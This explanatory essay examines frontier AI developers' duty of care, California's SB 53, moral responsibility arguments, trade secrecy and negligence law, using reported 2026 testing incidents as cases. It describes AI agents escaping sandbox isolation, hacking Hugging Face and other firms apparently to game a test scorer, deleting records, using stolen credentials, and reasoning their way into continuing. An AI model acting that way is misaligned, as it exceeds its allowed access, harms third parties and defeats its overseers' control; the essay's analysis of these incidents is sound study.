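# Frontier AI developers' duty to prevent serious harm, and its conflict with open competition

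## What are developers asked to prevent, and what are they asked to reveal?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are among the best known. Many legislators, and much of the public, believe these companies owe others a duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company is taking those precautions without some information about how it builds and tests its models. A competitor could use some of that information to copy or surpass the company's products. How serious this conflict is depends on what the company has to reveal, and to whom.

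California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 and enacted in September 2025, defines "frontier developer" more exactly. The full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an archive of AI laws. Under SB 53, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Computing power is only a proxy for capability, so a company whose training method needs less computing might build an equally capable model without crossing the threshold, and models that cross it will eventually fall behind the frontier. Legislators seem to have expected the definitions to become outdated,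 since they told a state agency to review them every year, starting by January 2027.

### What counts as serious harm

People may use a model deliberately to hurt others. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that state-sponsored hackers had used its model Claude to try to break into American government systems (Porcaro, 2026, *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*). Harm can also happen by accident, when somebody sets up a system wrongly. The field uses the term "loss of control" for cases where a system acts against its operators' wishes, for instance by getting around limits they have placed on it. These categories overlap a good deal in practice.

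SB 53 covers only the extreme end. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
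- carry out, without meaningful human supervision, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, and lawful activity of the federal government.

This bar is high enough to exclude a risk of forty deaths, though an ordinary duty of care would cover such a risk. But the definition concerns risk, and an incident that does little damage can still be evidence of a large risk. That is the main reason a run of fairly minor break-ins in 2026 drew so much attention.

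### The testing incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of very hard cybersecurity problems. It had reduced the usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do. The models got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and, over several days, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. About 700 agents (copies of the models, each working through a task on its own) took part. OpenAI (2026) at first said they were looking for the test's solutions. But according to Forlini (2026), two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, later concluded that the agents already had a way to produce answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick the automatic scorer into accepting them.

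The damage was modest, and nothing in the published accounts comes near 50 casualties or a billion dollars. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the company later said that five datasets of customer content were involved, all apparently connected with cybersecurity tests. OpenAI found that its models had also entered four accounts on four other services. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke and wants strict liability for such cases, still called the reported data loss "fairly benign".

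OpenAI's admissions about its own conduct are more troubling. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly the next day. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and called it a "warning shot". It conceded that one of its teams had seen agents reach the internet without permission as early as late May, and that it had not run its existing monitors of the models' written reasoning on these tests. OpenAI estimated that the current version of that monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

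In the August post, OpenAI wrote that early signals "should" have triggered an earlier response. The technical report of the same day, which Forlini quotes, uses "could" instead. The difference may matter in court, because "should" comes much closer to admitting a lapse.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint alleges that the company publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators of more than 80. No court has tested this allegation, and a loss-of-control incident is not necessarily a successful attack. An OpenAI spokesman responded that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major lab has found (Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026).

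OpenAI's July disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which Anthropic's Claude models entered the systems of real organisations. In September Anthropic reported a fourth case, which had occurred in January. An outside partner had built all four tests. Anthropic's instructions to the models described a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

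The harm varied from case to case. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share a name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of live data; Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and then used stolen credentials to get into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into one company's application but stopped once it had identified the target as real. In the January case an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it had been unable to abort its task. (The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its own tests of Mythos 5, and Meta announced in the same weeks that one of its models had hacked another company.)

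Anthropic's explanation changed as it investigated further. In July it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a mismatch between a model's behaviour and its makers' intentions). By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied on what Claude had written to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. It now identified recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It found no attempt at concealment.

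Hugging Face caught its intruder unaided, but when Anthropic reached two of the first three victims, neither had noticed anything, and they might otherwise never have known. A company's first account of its own failure can also be too favourable to the company, even when it volunteers that account. Both facts support some duty to disclose, but they don't settle who should be told or how much.

### Three demands and four recipients

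Disclosing safety information and giving others access to AI are separate demands, though public debate tends to combine them. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, responded to the incident by saying that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret" and called for broad access to AI for every defender. But a company could publish every safety test it runs and still refuse to sell to a competitor. Hugging Face also combined the two demands in its requests to OpenAI. It wanted the agents' full records and $100 million worth of computing power, and OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*.

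Developers face three kinds of demand. The first is to take precautions. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* mentions that OpenAI paused the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra over security concerns, and no outsider needed to know the details for that pause to protect people. The second is to tell someone about the precautions or their failure. SB 53 mostly imposes this kind of demand, requiring developers to publish safety frameworks (written plans for limiting catastrophic risk) and report to the state. The third is to let rivals use one's product. Business Standard's *Nvidia buys AI platform Hugging Face from OpenAI* reports that when the chipmaker Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for about $13 billion, it promised that the platform would keep supporting other chipmakers. (The headline is wrong about the seller, since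 OpenAI did not own Hugging Face.) Nvidia made that promise voluntarily, but it would be compelled access if a law forced a company to do the same.

What developers are asked to reveal also depends on the audience. Officials have been the most insistent. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026) announced a subpoena to the company, and *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General) reports that a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from it. Outside auditors examine evidence that the company does not publish. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, as they describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Anthropic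 has since given METR wide access to investigate Anthropic's own four incidents.

| | The public | An official | An auditor | A competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Take precautions** | OpenAI pauses the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | | | |
| **Tell someone** | Anthropic publishes an account of its testing incidents | Alabama subpoenas OpenAI | METR and Redwood staff study agents' records at OpenAI | Hugging Face asks OpenAI for the agents' full records |
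| **Let rivals use the product** | | | | Nvidia promises that Hugging Face will keep supporting other chipmakers |

The columns overlap. Competitors can read whatever a company tells the public. An auditor may also need more than documents. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models themselves and search the training data. This is a form of access, but it is for inspecting the product, and an auditor has no product of its own to improve with what it learns.

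A company that receives records may also change owners later. Hugging Face asked for OpenAI's records as the victim of a break-in, and it does not compete directly with OpenAI in training the largest models. Six weeks later it had agreed to join Nvidia, a much larger company that has released more than 500 models, according to Scripps News' *Nvidia to spend billions on Hugging Face*. If OpenAI had handed over all the records in July without conditions, Nvidia would have been in line to acquire them.

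### Why secrecy matters so much to these firms

The legal assets a developer risks losing through disclosure are mostly trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The category is very wide. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) includes model weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), details of training data and computing power, research ideas, and knowledge of what does not work. Even the fact that a company is pursuing a particular capability can qualify.

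Patents and copyright suit AI developers less well. A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention, usually for up to twenty years from the application, but the inventor must publish a description good enough for a skilled reader to reproduce it. This exchange suits a firm poorly when its best method may be out of date in two years and its rivals train their models in private, where copying is hard to detect. American courts also refuse patents on abstract ideas, so many mathematical techniques may not be patentable. Copyright protects a program's code but not the method behind it, so a rival that learns how a training technique works can write its own code. It is doubtful whether copyright covers model weights at all, since American law requires a human author and an automated process sets the numbers.

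A trade secret needs no registration and has no expiry date, but it lasts only as long as the secrecy does. The owner of a patent or copyright can publish the work and still sue people who copy it, whereas a developer that publishes a trade secret loses the protection. Trade secret law also does not stop a rival from working out the same thing independently.

Safety information can also be a commercial secret. Hattingh imagines a developer with a new and highly efficient testing procedure that any competitor could reconstruct from its basic premise. The public would need to know how the test works to judge it, but disclosing that would let rivals copy it for free.

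Some disclosures give competitors less help. In its August post, Anthropic revealed that it had flagged more than 10% of its training environments (the practice tasks on which a model learns) during a month-long freeze in the spring, for faults such as broken tasks or rewards for cheating. Knowledge of what does not work can be a trade secret, so this might well have qualified. A rival could learn from the figure that its own environments need checking, but little about how to build better ones. OpenAI's disclosure in July similarly gave Anthropic a reason to search its own records.

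A developer can take precautions without revealing anything to a rival, although they can slow the developer down. Letting a rival use the product is meant to help that rival. Demands for disclosure are harder, because the same page may show both that a company was careless and how its models work. Which demands can a developer meet, and to whom can it disclose information, without helping a rival build what it has built?

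## Why would a developer be morally responsible for what its system does?

Suppose a stranger buys access to a frontier model and uses it to attack a hospital. The model finds a way into the network and writes the software that locks the patient records. Surgeons cancel three days of operations, and a patient dies who would otherwise have lived. The attacker is plainly to blame. The developer has never heard of the hospital, and its terms of service forbid this kind of use. Does the developer share the blame, or owe the hospital anything?

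*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who rated how responsible various groups are for dealing with 24 kinds of AI risk. For nearly all 24, the median rating put developers of general-purpose models at "highly" or "primarily" responsible. These ratings don't explain why developers would be responsible, though, and some arguments for holding them responsible fit the hospital case better than others.

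### What connects the developer to the hospital

People are normally responsible for harm they cause. Here the attacker caused the harm and the developer made it easier. Making harm easier can't be enough for blame, since the electricity company did that too. The developer differs in how much it added to the attacker's abilities and how easily it could have foreseen the use. The model added little if it only saved an expert an afternoon's work, but nearly everything if the attacker could not have written the software alone. SB 53 makes a similar distinction in its exception for information available elsewhere. A developer comes much closer to causing harm directly when its system does the harm without an outside attacker, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

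Even without the attack, the patients would have a complaint, because the developer exposed them to a risk without asking them. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, starts from a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, which holds unless something outweighs it. Taken literally, such a right would stop nearly everything. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* points out that requiring everyone's actual consent would give every member of society a veto. Hansson answers that others may override the right if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger pedestrians, but most pedestrians also travel by road under much the same rules.

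This is stricter than ordinary risk analysis, which multiplies the probability of each harm by its severity and compares the total with the total benefit. In slides on the website of KTH, the Stockholm institute where he has taught, Hansson calls it a myth that decisions should rest on that comparison. Suppose a model earns its customers $1 billion a year and imposes an expected loss of $20 million on hospital patients. The totals clearly favour release, but Hansson would ask what the patients get out of it. They might get a lot, if their hospital uses the same model to find holes in its own network. If the benefits all go to software companies, the patients still have a complaint, however large the total. Hansson's test depends heavily on what counts as "equitable", and it won't produce a number. But it explains why a developer that releases a dangerous model without safeguards can't defend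 itself by pointing out that no attack followed, since it still put the patients at risk.

The developer's control and knowledge are probably the strongest reasons to hold it responsible for what happens to the hospital. The developer decides what the model refuses to do, who gets an account and whether anyone monitors for attacks. It has also seen the model's test results. The hospital has neither this control nor this knowledge. The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, loses most of its control on the day of release, but the decision to release the model was within its control.

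Ordinary people seem to reason similarly. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave British and American participants short stories about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. In one story, a malicious user orders the hack. The developer had found in testing that the system could attack banks, but released it to get ahead of competitors. Participants blamed the user more than the developer, but rated the developer as better able to foresee the harm.

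The developer also earns money from the model, and it seems fair that whoever profits from a risky activity should bear the losses. That is a good reason to make the developer pay for the harm, but not to blame it. The developer may have earned only twenty dollars from the attacker's subscription, and a charity that gave away the same model with the same safeguards would expose the patients to the same risk.

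Finally, a company can take on responsibility by inviting people to rely on it. If the hospital had bought the developer's model to guard its network, it would have a strong claim of this kind, but a hospital that never used the model has no direct one.

### A duty to find out

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues from reliance that the developer of an AI assistant can become a fiduciary to people who use it over weeks or months. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who exercises judgement over another person's important interests and must put those interests first. The developer controls how the assistant behaves and can change it at will, while users cannot inspect the training or the monitoring. This power doesn't by itself make the developer a fiduciary, since employers have similar power over employees without being their fiduciaries. Lange argues that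 the developer must also have undertaken to act for the user. A company in effect does this when it designs an assistant to seem attentive and concerned, whatever its terms of service say, and the user reasonably relies on that undertaking.

Lange derives four duties from this: loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Care includes a duty to investigate. For example, a user might slide into delusion over several months while the assistant agrees with everything. No single conversation looks alarming, and the user is badly placed to notice the change, but the developer could find the pattern in its records. Lange argues that if the developer could have looked and did not, it has breached its duty, even if it could not have prevented the harm.

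A developer cannot escape this duty by designing a system that leaves nothing to monitor, unless it honestly did so to protect privacy. It also cannot simply declare that monitoring would cost too much. Lange wants independent reviewers to check such claims, using the training data and the company's cost models, and to have the authority to publish what they find. Those reviewers would see information very close to the company's trade secrets.

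A developer's duty to find out how much risk its system poses does not have to rest on a fiduciary relationship. This matters in the hospital case because Lange's duties are owed to users, and the user there is the attacker. Hansson's test lets a developer expose patients to risk only under certain conditions, and a developer cannot know whether it meets them if it has not tried to learn how large the risk is. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) also argues that it is indefensible for a decision-maker to ignore all early signs of danger that fall short of full scientific proof.

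A case from the arms trade is more like the hospital example, because its victims are third parties. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen describes an official who approves a sale to a brutal regime without looking at the evidence. The sale does no extra harm, and the evidence would have shown that it wouldn't. The official still seems to act wrongly, because anyone selling weapons to such a regime should presume that the sale will hurt people until they have checked. This presumption is weaker for an AI developer, because most customers of a general-purpose model want it for something harmless. It gets stronger once the developer knows that the model is good at breaking into networks.

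Carro and Lagnado's participants were not inclined to accept ignorance as an excuse either. In a second version of the story, the developer had skipped the security tests instead of ignoring their results. Participants rated the developer about as much a cause of the harm as before, and about as blameworthy. But the user also changed in this version, asking only for money, and the AI system decides on its own to hack the banks. Without a malicious user to blame, participants may have blamed the developer more, which could hide some leniency towards the developer's ignorance.

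### Can the developer pass the blame on?

An attacker's choice to attack does not by itself excuse the developer. It is the developer's most obvious defence, because people often think a free and deliberate act ends the responsibility of anyone who acted earlier. But a night watchman who leaves the door open is not excused when a burglar walks through it, because he was hired to guard against burglars. Similarly, developers train models to refuse to help with attacks because attackers exist. The defence is much stronger when the developer took reasonable precautions and the attacker got round them. What counts as reasonable is a question for negligence law as well as morality.

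Suppose instead that the stranger asked only for money, and the model picked the hospital. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". Manufacturers normally answer for their products because they can know and control how they behave. A machine that learns may act in ways its maker could not have predicted, so the maker lacks the control that responsibility requires. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) summarises the dilemma as a choice between banning such machines and accepting that nobody is responsible for what they do. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives a legal example in which a user tells an AI system to write a report on market trends, and the system sets up further agents that copy protected material on a large scale. Nobody can sue the agents, the user gave only an innocent instruction, and the developer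 can plead that it sold a general-purpose tool.

Matthias concludes too quickly that a developer who can't predict a system's particular acts can't predict the kinds of act it will commit. The developer could predict that a model good at breaking into networks, given a vague goal and a lot of freedom, would sometimes break into one, even if it could not have predicted an attack on a particular hospital on a particular day. That is enough to make precautions worth taking. A zookeeper has to lock the tiger's cage even though he can't predict whom an escaped tiger would bite. If a developer has no idea what its model might do, it has a reason to test for longer, to give the model less freedom, or not to release it. OpenAI had even received a specific warning in late May, before the July break-in.

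Some gap in responsibility may remain. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) distinguishes gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. A careful developer whose model did something nobody could have imagined may deserve no blame, which would leave a gap in culpability. But the developer can still explain what happened, help the hospital recover and change the model.

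The attack also had many contributors. Researchers published the methods behind the model, a cloud company ran the computers, and the hospital put off a software update. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about government officials, called this the "problem of many hands": so many people contribute to a decision that no one of them seems responsible for the result. Thompson proposed asking what each person did and could have known, rather than just blaming the person at the top or the group as a whole. Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in the 1990s and added that people treat bugs as inevitable and blame the computer. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) cites her in warning that, with autonomous agents, responsibility may become "so diffuse as to lose its bite".

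At the opposite extreme, the philosopher Luciano Floridi would by default hold everyone whose actions contributed to a result fully responsible for it, whether or not they intended it. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) applies this rule to the people who build AI hacking tools. Under the rule, nobody can escape responsibility by pointing out that many others contributed. But it also makes the cloud company and the researchers fully responsible by default, so who is finally held responsible depends almost entirely on what counts as a reason to override the default.

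Jonathan Glover (2003) gives a more careful reply in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish edition of an English essay from 1975. He imagines a hundred bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch. A week later they return, feeling guilty. Each bowl holds a hundred beans, so this time each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to any villager, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit has still done a hundredth of the harm, or one lunch's worth.

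The developer's share of responsibility for the hospital attack is not especially small, because it trained the model, chose its safeguards and decided to release it. Many people inside the company did this work. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, would place the duty on individual engineers, who would need a licence and could lose it for careless work. A licence might give an engineer the standing to refuse an order. But managers usually decide when to release a model, and an engineer who resigns in protest may not stop them.

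### "If we do not build it, someone less careful will"

The competitive excuse is harder to answer because it could sometimes be true. A developer may accept everything so far but reply that holding back would not have protected the hospital, because a rival would have built a similar model anyway, with weaker safeguards.

The classic version of the problem comes from Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He has poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist offers to find him work in a laboratory that researches chemical weapons, which George opposes. The older man says that if George refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples, who will probably pursue the research with greater zeal. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their results, seems bound to tell George to accept. Williams doubted that this could be right. He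 thought utilitarianism leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do, and that a person's integrity depends on this idea. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) applies the idea to AI companies and concludes that it matters a great deal whether we build the bad model or someone else does.

However, if building the model really would make the hospital safer, the patients could fairly resent a developer that refused in order to preserve its integrity. Glover raises this objection against Williams, arguing that people who refuse on principle may be protecting their own purity while others suffer the consequences.

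The appeal to integrity also helps the developer's defence that the user intervened. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) explains that Williams objected to "negative responsibility", the doctrine that we are answerable for things other people do. If he was right, the attack is mainly the attacker's responsibility. But it is hard to combine this defence with the competitive excuse that a rival would have done worse, because that excuse takes into account other people's choices, which the defence sets aside.

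Glover prefers to answer the excuse on its own terms. He is willing to judge an act by the difference it makes, but he thinks people overlook side effects. A chemist who turns down weapons work may do something useful instead. The refusal may also slightly change what colleagues find respectable, and it leaves the chemist free to campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. Glover calls self-reinforcing effects spirals. For example, a small party that loses votes looks hopeless and so loses more. He concedes that side effects won't always settle the matter, and that a chemist with no influence, a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the job.

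A frontier developer is in a different position from that chemist. Williams thought that setting a precedent would not matter in George's case, partly because George was not a public enough figure, but investors and rivals watch a leading AI company closely. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* warns that a company which builds the most effective version of a dubious model puts others at a disadvantage if they don't follow. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) calls this kind of reasoning self-fulfilling, because companies that all act on it create the race that each of them fears. That paper is about the mistreatment of digital copies of human brains, but its criticism applies here too, as does its claim that the leading company has a special burden not to feed a dangerous race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that a country has no urgent need to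 race to build artificial general intelligence if the others are not planning to build it quickly. How much rivalry changes companies' conduct is an empirical question.

There is a more basic difference between George and a developer. The laboratory has one vacancy, so if George takes the job, the zealous chemist does not get it. AI development has no fixed number of vacancies. When a careful company builds a model, the careless company can build one too, and the attacker now has two to choose from. Let *R* be the number of hospital attacks a year that people would carry out with rivals' models if the developer stayed out. Let *R′* be that number if the developer builds its model, and *D* the number of attacks that people carry out with the developer's own model. Building makes hospitals safer only if

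*D* + *R′* < *R*

Suppose rivals' models alone would lead to ten attacks, and the developer's own model leads to three. The developer then reduces the total only if it brings the rivals' figure below seven. An attacker who switches from a rival's model to the developer's leaves the total unchanged, because *D* rises by one as *R′* falls by one. The developer might lower the total by taking customers and money from careless rivals, by inventing safeguards that they adopt, or by helping hospitals defend themselves, but none of these follows just from being the more careful company. If a rival would have released an equal model a year later, the developer's release also gives hospitals a year less to prepare.

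Christensen argues that a seller can't claim to make no difference just because other suppliers exist. In 2014 the Hong Kong police used British-made tear gas on protesters, and Philip Hammond, then Britain's foreign secretary, remarked that they could have bought it from the United States. Christensen replies that the seller must also know whether other suppliers would have sold as much, as soon and at the same price, or might have refused. Price matters because a cheap supplier leaves the buyer with money for more weapons. Britain has also issued open licences that set no limit on quantity and require no record of value, so the government doesn't know what it has let companies sell and can hardly know what difference the sales made. An AI developer that doesn't track what customers do with its model is in much the same position.

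For the excuse to work, then, all of these would have to be true:

- Rivals would soon offer a model about as useful to attackers, at a price that attackers can pay.
- The developer's presence reduces the harm from rivals' models by more than its own model adds, even after counting any speeding-up of the race.
- The developer stays more careful than its rivals when care costs it customers.
- It had good evidence for all this before it built the model.

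Some companies that use the excuse probably don't meet these conditions. They can't all be right that a rival is less careful, since one of them must be the least careful.

Even a developer that meets them has justified only its decision to build. Its excuse is that it is more careful than its rivals, so it has to take that care, which includes trying to find out about harm. It still owes the hospital a warning if it sees an attack coming, and help afterwards. It should also be willing to stop if its careless rivals gave up. Christensen distinguishes exporters who sell only when they expect the sale to make no difference from exporters who would sell regardless, and a developer that would carry on without those rivals belongs with the second group. If its concern is that rivals would do worse, it has little reason to oppose a well-drafted rule that binds them all.

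The developer's profits also remain morally awkward. Christensen discusses the philosopher Victor Tadros's example of a man who kills a villager whom a soldier was about to kill anyway, and gets some jellybeans for it. The villager is no worse off, but the killing is surely wrong. The comparison is loose, because AI developers do not intend attacks on hospitals. Still, there is something exploitative about making money by making other people more vulnerable. A developer could answer part of this complaint by spending some of the money to protect hospitals.

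### Does a firm have a moral claim to its secrets?

If the developer has a duty to find out about harm, the hospital may reasonably want to know what the developer found. The developer might object that the information belongs to it. Several moral arguments support keeping such information secret, each to protect something different.

One argument for letting a developer keep its findings secret appeals to effort. A company that spent years and billions of dollars learning how to train a model seems to deserve the benefit, while a rival that takes the method without paying does not. This is a persuasive reason to withhold the method from the rival, but a much weaker reason to withhold warnings from people in danger. A company that discovers its model can break into hospitals' computer systems has no right to hide this from the hospitals just because the discovery took effort. The effort was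 also not all the company's own, since developers rely on published research and on text that other people wrote.

The argument from incentives is that if rivals could copy every advance at once, companies would invest less in making advances, and the public would lose. Because this argument rests on public benefit rather than on what anyone deserves, it justifies secrecy only as far as secrecy leads to investment worth having. The case for secrecy is stronger for a method that makes models cheaper to run than for one that makes them better at attacking networks. Safety work needs incentives too. A company may be slow to pay for a new testing procedure that its competitors will get free. And if it must publish every failure it discovers, it has a reason not to look for failures, which is the chosen ignorance that Lange condemns. A duty to publish findings could therefore backfire unless companies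 also have a duty to look for failures.

Whether a law is fair to rival companies depends on how it treats each compared with the others. If a law makes one company publish its methods while its competitors read them and publish nothing, that company has a fair complaint, even if it deserved no reward and would have invested anyway. The complaint is weaker if every competitor has to publish the same things, though the company with the best methods still loses most. The company has little reason to complain if an inspector reads the documents and doesn't show them to competitors.

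The hospital is not a competitor either. After the attack, it needs to know how the attacker got in, what the model did on its network and whether the developer had seen anything similar before. The developer may have to keep some of those details from the public for a while, since the next attacker could use them, so it should tell the hospital privately. The hospital has little use for the training method, which a rival would most want to see.

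## What does reasonable care require of a developer?

To be compensated for three days of cancelled operations, the hospital needs a legal claim against the developer, not just a moral one. Tort law lets people sue those who harm them. American judges have made most of this law case by case, and it differs from state to state. Its most general rule is negligence, which covers AI companies without any new statute. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), everyone has a duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. The duty doesn't come from a contract, so a developer owes it to anyone its work foreseeably puts at risk, including a hospital that has never used its model.

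### The four parts of a negligence claim

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff has to prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, a harm that the law compensates, and a causal link between the breach and the harm. In October 2026, a panel in Washington discussed how these requirements apply when AI agents act on their own, using OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face as an example (Keith 2026, *Panel*). Suppose Hugging Face sued OpenAI over the break-in.

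A negligence claim by Hugging Face against OpenAI could fail on the question of duty. The general duty of care concerns injury to people and damage to property. OpenAI's agents got into datasets and took credentials, and Hugging Face's main loss was presumably the time its staff spent investigating and repairing, which is economic loss. Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence law requires care against purely economic loss only in narrow circumstances. A judge might therefore dismiss the case without asking how careless OpenAI had been. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a duty wherever a model does something closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. That duty would cover Hugging Face's case, because breaking into a company's computers is a crime when a person does it.

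OpenAI looks weakest on breach. The panel asked whether it had isolated the training environment properly, watched the agents and reacted quickly enough. OpenAI has admitted to the early warning in May and the unused monitors, which makes its conduct hard to defend on any of these points. The law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) adds that independent researchers have tied a May attack on RubyGems, a software registry, to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI says it is investigating. It also cannot easily call the accident unimaginable, because two years earlier van der Merwe and colleagues had described a scenario in which a model writes a computer worm during a test and the worm escapes through a gap in the company's containment.

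OpenAI could fairly reply that it had to reduce the safeguards to find out what the models could do, and that finding this out is itself a precaution. But that doesn't explain why it tested them without monitoring.

Causation requires that the damage done by OpenAI's agents would not have happened without OpenAI's carelessness. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm before the breach, which is close to an admission. But its lawyers could argue that the version it had in July would have missed the attack.

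Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours stricter rules for AI, thinks this requirement will defeat many victims' claims. If a developer skipped a round of tests, for example, a victim would struggle to prove that the tests would have caught the fault. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when the carelessness is obvious. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain chose not to search for a sailor whom nobody had seen for more than five hours. Nobody could show that a search would have found the man alive, but the appeals court still ordered the shipowner to pay full damages.

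Hugging Face's case is therefore strong on breach and weak on duty and damage. The hospital's case is nearly the reverse. A patient died, so the harm is clear, but a criminal's act came between the developer's conduct and the death. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts now tend to excuse a defendant for someone else's misuse only if the misuse was unforeseeable. AI companies have warned about misuse so often that they can hardly claim they didn't foresee it. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, and states could split over AI in the same way.

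Most victims will also lack the detailed account that OpenAI published. Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction" rule to help them. If a chatbot urged a child to kill himself, the jury could infer carelessness from that behaviour alone, without expert evidence about the company's procedures. An English court applied the same idea in 1863, when it let a passer-by sue after a barrel of flour fell on him from a warehouse, although he couldn't say what the staff had done wrong. Under a stronger version of the rule, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

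### How much care is enough?

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose in New York harbour, drifted against a tanker whose propeller holed it, and sank. The attendant who should have been aboard had been away for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand considered whether the barge's owner should have kept someone there. He compared the burden of the precaution (*B*) with the probability of an accident (*P*) multiplied by the loss (*L*). Most precautions reduce a risk without ending it, so the usual modern version of the Hand formula uses the fall in probability, from *P*₀ without the precaution to *P*₁ with it. A defendant is negligent if it leaves out a precaution for which

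*B* < (*P*₀ − *P*₁) × *L*

Suppose a developer's way of testing models could lead to an accident that costs other people $1 billion. The chance is 1 in 500 each year, and better isolation would cut it to 1 in 5,000. Isolation would therefore reduce the expected cost of accidents by (0.002 − 0.0002) × $1 billion, or $1.8 million a year. The developer has to install it if it costs $1.5 million a year, but not if it costs $3 million.

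Barges break loose often enough for a harbour judge to have some idea of the odds. Nobody has a record of billion-dollar AI accidents from which to work out a rate. Two competent experts might easily differ by a factor of a hundred:

| Yearly chance without the precaution | Yearly chance with it | Most the developer must spend each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 1 in 500 | $18 million |
| 1 in 500 | 1 in 5,000 | $1.8 million |
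| 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50,000 | $180,000 |

At $3 million a year, the isolation is well worth buying on the figures in the top row, but far too expensive on those in the bottom row. A developer would have an 82% chance of going ten years without an accident if the annual risk were 1 in 50, and a 99.8% chance if it were 1 in 5,000. Because an accident-free decade is likely in both cases, it would be very weak evidence of which expert is right.

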